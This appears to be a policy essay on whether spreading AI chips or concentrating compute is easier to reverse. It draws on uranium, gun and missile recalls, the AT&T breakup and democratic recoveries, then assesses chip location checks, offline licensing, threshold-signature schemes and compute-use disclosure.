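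When a government does cooperate, the physical work can be quick. In 2026, American and Venezuelan experts removed 13.5 kilograms of nuclear material from a Venezuelan reactor less than six weeks after the Americans' first site visit, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency that ran the operation. Research at the reactor had ended in 1991, so packing and shipping caused little of the 35-year delay.

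This case most resembles legal chip exports to large data centers in friendly countries. Remote access to compute could let owners continue most of their work after giving up their chips, as low-enriched fuel did for reactor operators who gave up highly enriched uranium. But uranium is easier to recall in some ways. Inspectors can weigh it, and the recipients were states or reactor operators supervised by states. The amount needed for a bomb also doesn't shrink every year, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability does. However, chips wear out, while stored uranium stays dangerous indefinitely.

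### Guns from half a million owners

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, the federal government and all eight states and territories agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and to buy them from their owners. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, report that people surrendered 643,726 banned guns. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners received about A$304 million, and the federal government paid about A$61 million more for administration and publicity. These figures exclude dealers' claims for lost business.

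The buyback removed about a fifth of all guns in Australia. Nobody knows what share of the banned guns it removed, because some states had no register. Reuter and Mouzos give a range of 40% to 80%. The auditors found an official estimate of 1.5 million relevant guns, which would put the share at about 43%, but the government considered its figures too unreliable to set a target. New Zealand had the same problem after its 2019 ban. Owners there handed in or modified 61,332 guns out of an estimated 55,000 to 240,000, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020), so the scheme may have reached a quarter of the guns or nearly all of them. A government that recalled unregistered chips might not know afterward whether it could safely rely on a pause.

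Australian owners also turned in weapons that were already illegal, including machine guns and rocket launchers. The Northern Territory paid about A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. This suggests an amnesty with payment might bring out some smuggled chips. But most of the guns collected posed little risk. In Victoria, nearly half were low-powered rimfire rifles, and only about one in a thousand was an automatic. A chip recall could similarly collect many chips from universities but few from anyone planning a secret training run.

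Many guns had stayed unregistered. Owners registered 72,000 firearms during a four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001. A legal loophole in Queensland also briefly let owners take "inoperable" guns off the register, and two dealers sold a substantial number that buyers then reassembled in other states. The draft AI treaty's rule on broken chips is meant to prevent the same kind of evasion.

Scholars disagree about how much the buyback reduced the number of gun-owning households. Leigh and Neill, in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, say the number nearly halved, while Reuter and Mouzos think it changed little because many households owned several guns. The disagreement matters because a second recall would be easier if fewer households had guns.

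After two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, Australia's federal government announced another buyback, but this time only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory joined. Up to 274,000 guns could be returned in New South Wales, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. That is a slow start, but only six police stations were accepting guns, and higher payments for expensive models don't begin until 2027. The other states' refusal to join is clearer evidence that a national recall needs more than the national government's support.

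Guns and small chip clusters both have many private owners and poor records. But one gun is dangerous by itself, whereas a frontier training run takes thousands of chips working together. A chip recall could therefore succeed even if it missed many scattered chips. Guns can also last for decades in a cupboard, while chips age quickly and need power and cooling to work.

### Missiles that nobody had to return

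The US tried to recover Stinger missiles from Afghanistan without having any authority over the people who held them. In the 1980s, the CIA had supplied these shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, through Pakistan's intelligence service, to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. After the Soviet withdrawal, it tried to buy back the unused ones. The journalist Steve Coll reports in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that the CIA had supplied between 2,000 and 2,500 missiles, and that about 600 were still missing in 1996. The others were not all recovered, because Afghan fighters had fired many of them.

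The CIA paid roughly $80,000 to $150,000 for each missile, by Coll's account. Protecting a single airliner against such missiles would have cost more, between $1 million and $3 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2005). But some holders refused every offer. The Taliban, for instance, kept theirs in case of a war with Iran.

High prices can also backfire. Reuter and Mouzos point out that a buyback guarantees gun owners a minimum price, which may encourage people to acquire more guns if they expect another buyback. A government that repeatedly offered high prices for chips could encourage stockpiling in the same way.

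The missiles are the closest match for smuggled chips in a country that refuses to cooperate, because both passed through intermediaries and outsiders have no list of who holds them. But a missile is much easier to hide than a working data center, and a few hidden missiles could bring down airliners, while training a frontier model takes far more than a few chips.

### Two attempts to open up AT&T

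For much of the 20th century, AT&T provided most American telephone service, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. In 1949, the Justice Department sued to separate the two companies. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, opposed the split. In 1956, the case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of most unregulated businesses, including computing, and to license its existing patents, mostly for free.

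Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that opening the patents led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications. They found no effect within that industry, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. Mandated access to compute might work similarly, helping biologists and small software companies without weakening compute owners' hold on frontier AI.

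The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the department to drop the case because he considered AT&T's network vital to national security. Similar dependence might stop a government from breaking up a large compute owner, but in AT&T's case the department's antitrust chief, William Baxter, refused to drop it. AT&T settled in January 1982, and at the start of 1984 its local telephone businesses became seven independent regional companies. In return, AT&T was allowed to enter the computer business.

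The breakup came 35 years after the first suit and was later partly reversed. By the end of 2006, one of the seven companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken the AT&T name. Competition in long-distance and mobile service had changed the industry by then, so the mergers did not restore the old monopoly.

The AT&T example also makes breakups look more likely to succeed than they are, because people remember the successful ones. The Justice Department abandoned a 13-year case against IBM on the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. A fair success rate should include the cases that prosecutors dropped, lost or never dared to bring.

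The AT&T breakup is most comparable to selling whole data centers, which could keep operating under new owners as the local telephone companies did. But AT&T faced a working court and regulators who already oversaw its prices, and its telephones didn't make it better than the government at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. A company whose AI was more capable than its regulator's might be better at all three, and nine years would be a very long time to wait for a remedy.

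### How often countries recover their democracy

Rulers who have weakened the courts are a harder test of whether concentrated power can be undone than a company that obeys court orders. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries' electoral democracy from 0 to 1. Researchers using its data count a continuous decline of at least 0.1 in a country's score as an episode of autocratization. They call the episode a U-turn if a linked period of democratization closely follows.

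Marina Nord and colleagues (2025), in *When autocratization is reversed*, found 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, in which a country's democracy declined and then improved. U-turns made up 52% of all episodes of democratic decline, and 73% of those in the last 30 years. In about 90% of U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

These rates count countries that became dictatorships and later recovered as U-turns, so they don't measure how many threatened democracies survive. Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in *How democracies prevail* (2021) that only about one democracy in five avoids breaking down once a decline begins. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr found in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most of the recent recoveries they studied didn't last.

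The sample also leaves out some of the most entrenched rulers. A country that already scores close to 0 can't fall by another 0.1, so a country that has always been a dictatorship may not appear as a failed recovery. The rate for recent decades is less certain because some declines are still in progress. And some recoveries depended on foreign intervention, which would be little help against a government that dominated the world.

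U-turns are the best available guide to what would happen if a government and its favored companies entrenched themselves together. But past recoveries relied on soldiers, officials and workers whom rulers needed, so the 52% rate is probably too high for cases where a ruler could replace those people with AI systems.

### Does history show an asymmetry?

These rates can't be used as the chances of success in the earlier calculation, because recovering 60% of the guns is not the same as having a 60% chance that a recall works. None of the three recalls was clearly complete enough for a pause, whereas the 1956 patent licenses did a lot of good outside telecommunications even though AT&T stayed whole.

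That difference in how complete a reversal must be is a reason to keep chips concentrated. Otherwise, past cases give little support to a general rule that spreading a technology is harder to undo than concentrating power. Australia collected guns from more than half a million people in a year, while the Justice Department took 35 years to break up one company.

The number of holders also mattered less than the number of governments that had to agree. Australia had many gun owners, but every government with authority over them had accepted the plan, and anyone in New South Wales who kept a banned gun risked up to 14 years in prison. The uranium was in only 35 countries, but its return took decades because each country could refuse. If the same is true of chips, recalling registered ones inside the United States might be fairly quick, even from thousands of owners, while recalling a smaller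 number from a few unwilling countries could be much harder.

Consent also mattered when governments tried to undo concentration. AT&T agreed to its breakup partly because it wanted to enter a new business, and the government could have kept fighting the company if it had refused. The historical cases therefore better support the view that reversal depends on consent and the strength of the state than the view that either spread or concentration is always harder to undo. A strong state can both recall chips and break up a company. But if the state itself holds the concentrated power, its strength still makes dispersed chips easier to recall while making its own control harder to undo.

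## Designs that keep both choices reversible

Relying on a strong state to reverse either choice won't reassure anyone who fears the state. Several proposed designs try not to depend on whoever turns out to be strongest. We can judge each by whether governments could still pause AI development after many people had gained compute, and whether anyone could still remove or restrain those who control that compute.

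### Renting chips, or owning them in someone else's building

Cloud access is the simplest design. It keeps a pause feasible however many customers there are, but it does not restrain the owner, who can usually withdraw access.

A university that rents 500 chips could instead buy them and keep them in a building that inspectors supervise. The draft treaty would move small clusters into such buildings in an emergency, but under this design they would start there. Owning the chips would protect the university more than renting them, because if the building's operator raised its prices or interfered with the university's work, the university could move its chips to another supervised site, provided that one had space, power and the right cooling.

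Ownership wouldn't protect the university from the government of the country where the building stands. Suppose 20 equal sites hold all of the world's AI chips. If all 20 are in the United States, the US government alone can pause or seize all of them. If they are split equally among five countries, each government can seize only the fifth of the chips on its own territory, but all five have to join a pause. A government that refused would have 4 million of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. Foreign inspectors at each site could at least warn the other governments about a seizure or a banned training run.

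The inspectors would need to recognize training without learning too much about what customers were doing. Barnett warns that someone might fool the monitoring equipment, or that rival governments might suspect this and stop trusting it. Those governments could then demand to see every program the chips run. As a last resort, a country could switch its chips off and let its rivals' inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. A pause could therefore continue even if the monitoring equipment failed, but people would lose the AI services that ran on those chips.

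### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would let owners keep chips in their own buildings while officials tracked them. As TechSpot explains, a chip exchanges messages with a server, which estimates the chip's location from their travel time. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Each chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another chip could answer for it.

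Tim Fist, a former engineer, told reporters that this method could identify the country a chip was in. That is enough to detect smuggling, but inspectors looking for a particular building would need a more precise location.

Companies have disagreed in public about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, though he has nothing in writing. Working prototypes on H100s are better evidence. Both the Center for AI Safety Action Fund,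 a group campaigning for the bill, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) describe them.

Nvidia went further on November 30, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for Commerce Department audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Those chips are probably less than 1% of the world's stock, and the new rule doesn't cover businesses that buy chips for their own use.

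Location checks would make a recall easier by giving officials a list of places to start looking, but they can't stop a chip from working. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and keep using it. Officials would then know the chip was missing, as Nvidia did when it counted chips at Megaspeed's sites, but not where it was. The checks also do little to restrain the holders of concentrated compute, and whoever keeps the records learns where everyone else's chips are.

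### The Chip Security Act

The bill the trade group opposed, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone had diverted them. A House committee announced its approval of the bill on March 26 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. As of early December 2026, apparently neither full chamber had passed it as a separate bill.

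Supporters now hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed including a group of chip bills in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That report doesn't name the bills, but the Chip Security Act is probably one of them. Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December.

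The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is weaker than its title suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic" inspections. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move chips out of the building beforehand, or bring missing ones back. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirements. Those requirements would apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so they would not help officials find chips that had spread among American owners.

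The bill also would not let officials switch chips off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process and left more intrusive controls for later study. Foster wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip.

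### Chips that stop without a new license

A chip that needs a regularly renewed license reverses the burden of a recall. Officials don't have to find the owner, because the owner has to come to them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists this idea, known as offline licensing, among its tools for a pause. It could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and builds in a way to recognize the licensing authority's digital signature.
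2. The owner asks the authority for a license, perhaps supplying proof of the chip's location or a recent inspection report.
3. The authority signs a license for that chip, which allows a fixed amount of work and carries a serial number so that nobody can use it twice.
4. The owner loads the license onto the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, which is why the method is called offline.
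5. The chip checks the signature and counts its operations as it works.
6. When it reaches the limit, it stops or slows to a crawl until the owner loads another license.

The authority starts a pause by no longer signing licenses. By the draft treaty's estimate, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a week's license would allow about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The authority would also have to stop owners from saving up licenses, for instance by refusing to issue a new one until the chip reports that it has nearly used up the last one.

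Short licenses make a pause take effect sooner. If owners had renewed monthly licenses just before the authority stopped signing, any cluster of more than about 390 H100e could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations before the licenses expired. A cluster would need about 1,700 H100e to do so with weekly licenses, and about 12,000 with daily ones. But short licenses also make accidental shutdowns more likely. If a cyberattack closed the licensing office for three days, chips with daily licenses would stop worldwide, while most of those with monthly licenses would keep working.

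That danger is close to Nvidia's main objection. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to attack and damage trust in American technology. Licensing needn't involve a secret back door, because owners would know about the requirement and nobody would have to send commands to their chips. But hospitals and banks would still depend on one system, and an attacker who stole the signing key could issue licenses during a pause. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn away from American technology, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes. If they bought unlicensed chips from Huawei instead, a pause would also be harder to enforce.

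In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers found that much of the technology for these mechanisms already existed in commercial products, such as phones that block unauthorized software. They expected that simple versions could come fairly soon through software updates, but that chips able to withstand a determined owner with physical access would take years to develop. Most of the visible progress since then has been on location checks. A license has to resist much stronger attacks than a location check does, because an owner who defeats it can keep running the chip during a pause.

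Older chips are another problem. If it took two years to build licensing into every new chip, and the world's stock kept doubling every seven to nine months, there would then be six to 11 times as many chips without licensing as there are today. Manufacturers might add a weaker version to some of these chips through updates, but owners who wanted to avoid a pause could refuse the updates.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

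Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a global version of this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wanted governments to be able to cut available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. Buterin would try legal liability first and restrict compute only if liability proved too weak.

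The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies couldn't keep one company's chips running while shutting down a competitor's. This is a good safeguard against favoritism, because a government that wanted to use the system against its critics would have to switch off its own data centers too. But officials couldn't exempt hospitals either, and a pause would interrupt services that a billion people use, so they might hesitate until the danger was extreme. The bodies also couldn't use the system to discipline a single company that abused its compute.

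Even a successful soft pause would leave between 200,000 and 2 million H100e running, out of the 20 million at the end of 2025. That is enough to train at least one frontier model if somebody gathered the hardware. Buterin accepted this because he wanted to slow AI development without controlling consumer devices or forcing every small country to join. A permanent ban would need stricter enforcement.

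### Who would control the licenses?

Licensing lets chips spread without giving up the ability to pause, but it concentrates power in whoever issues the licenses. An authority that can refuse a license to anyone could shut down a newspaper's or an opposition party's computers without owning any chips. Spreading the chips would offer little protection against a government that controlled the authority.

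One option is to divide control of the chips among several bodies. Suppose that chips run only if at least three of five independent bodies sign, and that each body has a 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants to abuse its power. If the captures are independent, the chance that at least three are captured is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single authority.

The signature rule also determines what someone who captures the signing bodies could do. If chips need signatures from three of five bodies, someone who controls three can keep their allies' chips running during a pause. They can also stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, since the other two bodies are too few. If all three of three bodies must sign, as in Buterin's proposal, evading a pause is very hard because it takes all three, but imposing one is much easier because any single body can refuse to sign.

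| Signatures needed | Chance that captured bodies could keep chips running during a pause | Chance that captured bodies could shut chips down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The low figures assume that each body's risk of capture is independent of the others', which is doubtful. One powerful country might put pressure on all five bodies, or all five might take advice from the same company's AI models. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event that captures all five at once, and separate captures make up the rest of each body's 10% risk. The chance that at least three are captured is then about 5.1%, nearly six times as high as before. If every capture came from such a shared event, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single body.

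The chips could also be a common cause of failure. If the manufacturer can install new software on them without anyone else's approval, it may be able to remove the license check or change whose signatures count. A government with authority over the manufacturer could order it to do so. Five bodies in five countries would then not protect anyone from that government unless software changes also needed their signatures.

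### When sharing power blocks a needed pause

Even a body that hasn't been captured can make the wrong decision, because evidence of danger may be unclear and each government may fear losing money or a military advantage. Suppose each of the five bodies has a 40% chance of recognizing in time that a pause is necessary, and they decide independently. The chance that at least three of them do so is 32%, lower than the 40% chance if one such body decided alone. If each has a 60% chance, the chance of a majority is 68%. Requiring a majority therefore makes a needed pause more likely only if each body is more likely than not to recognize the need for it.

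Capture and hesitation can also combine. If companies that oppose a pause control two of the five bodies, they need only one honest but doubtful body to side with them to keep the chips running.

Under Buterin's rule, any one of the three bodies can start a pause by not signing, so hesitation matters less. If each has a 40% chance of recognizing the danger, at least one will do so 78% of the time. But false alarms become a much bigger problem. If each body had a 1% chance every week of wrongly refusing or failing to sign, the chance of at least one unnecessary worldwide shutdown within a year would be 79%. If the rule instead required three signatures out of five, it would be about 0.05%.

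No rule keeps both risks low if the bodies have poor judgment or are all controlled by the same person or group. A compromise might let any one body impose a pause of a few weeks but require three of the five to extend it. Someone who controlled one body could then cause an expensive interruption but couldn't keep everyone's chips off indefinitely. The law would also have to limit how often a single body could do this, or that body could impose one short pause after another.

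### Sharing the weights of a central project

Other designs leave compute concentrated and try to limit what its holders can do with it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting a single national project to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share the resulting weights with the companies that adapted and sold its models. In the Forethought paper, they also mention limiting the project's right to make money, buy advertisements or invest in media companies.

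A government could easily stop such a project from training new models, since all the largest runs would happen in one place. The project also couldn't take back weights it had shared with the companies. If the project stopped cooperating, the companies could keep selling the models they already had, as long as they had chips to run them.

That protection would fade quickly. At the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a company whose newest weights were six months old would be about 5.5 times behind in effective compute. The project could therefore regain much of its advantage by withholding one new model. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's doubt that a central project's safeguards would last.

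Shared weights also make a pause harder to enforce if a model turns out to be dangerous. Officials would have to secure every company's copy, and each copy would give thieves another target. The design depends on pre-training being the most important stage. If companies could greatly improve a model afterward through reinforcement learning, they would need large clusters of their own, and a pause would have to cover those too.

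### Making companies show how they use compute

Disclosure requires less of compute holders than a license or a breakup does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log every job on its chips, including details such as who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. It would then convert its use of different chips to a common unit and classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable.

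Larsen and Dean's example is a company that uses 64% of its compute for research that improves AI capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Most of the rest runs safeguards or sits idle. Once outsiders could verify such figures, companies or governments could agree to move compute from capabilities research to other uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable.

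Classifying compute use would be hard. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they say many cases are borderline and they aren't confident in the details. A company might also hide a training run in a category that nobody examines closely. In their example, 7% of compute is idle. If OpenAI had reported the same share at the end of 2025, that would have been about 122,000 H100e, more than the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. An auditor would have to check that those chips were switched off, perhaps by measuring their power use.

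An auditor also needs to know how many chips a company has, or the company could leave a whole data center out of its logs without being caught. This should be easier with companies that rent chips, because the auditor can compare their logs with the cloud company's bills. Google and SpaceX own most of the chips they use, so the auditor would have to rely on chip makers' sales records or visit the sites. The audits would not reveal hidden clusters whose owners weren't part of the scheme.

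Disclosure could show when a holder of compute was becoming more dangerous, though it can't stop a training run or take chips away from anyone. For example, a company might begin to move chips from customers to its own research. Customers might see only longer waits or higher prices, which could have many causes. A verified fall in the customers' share of chips from 51% to 19% would be much harder to attribute to something else, and competitors and governments would see it while there might still be time to act.
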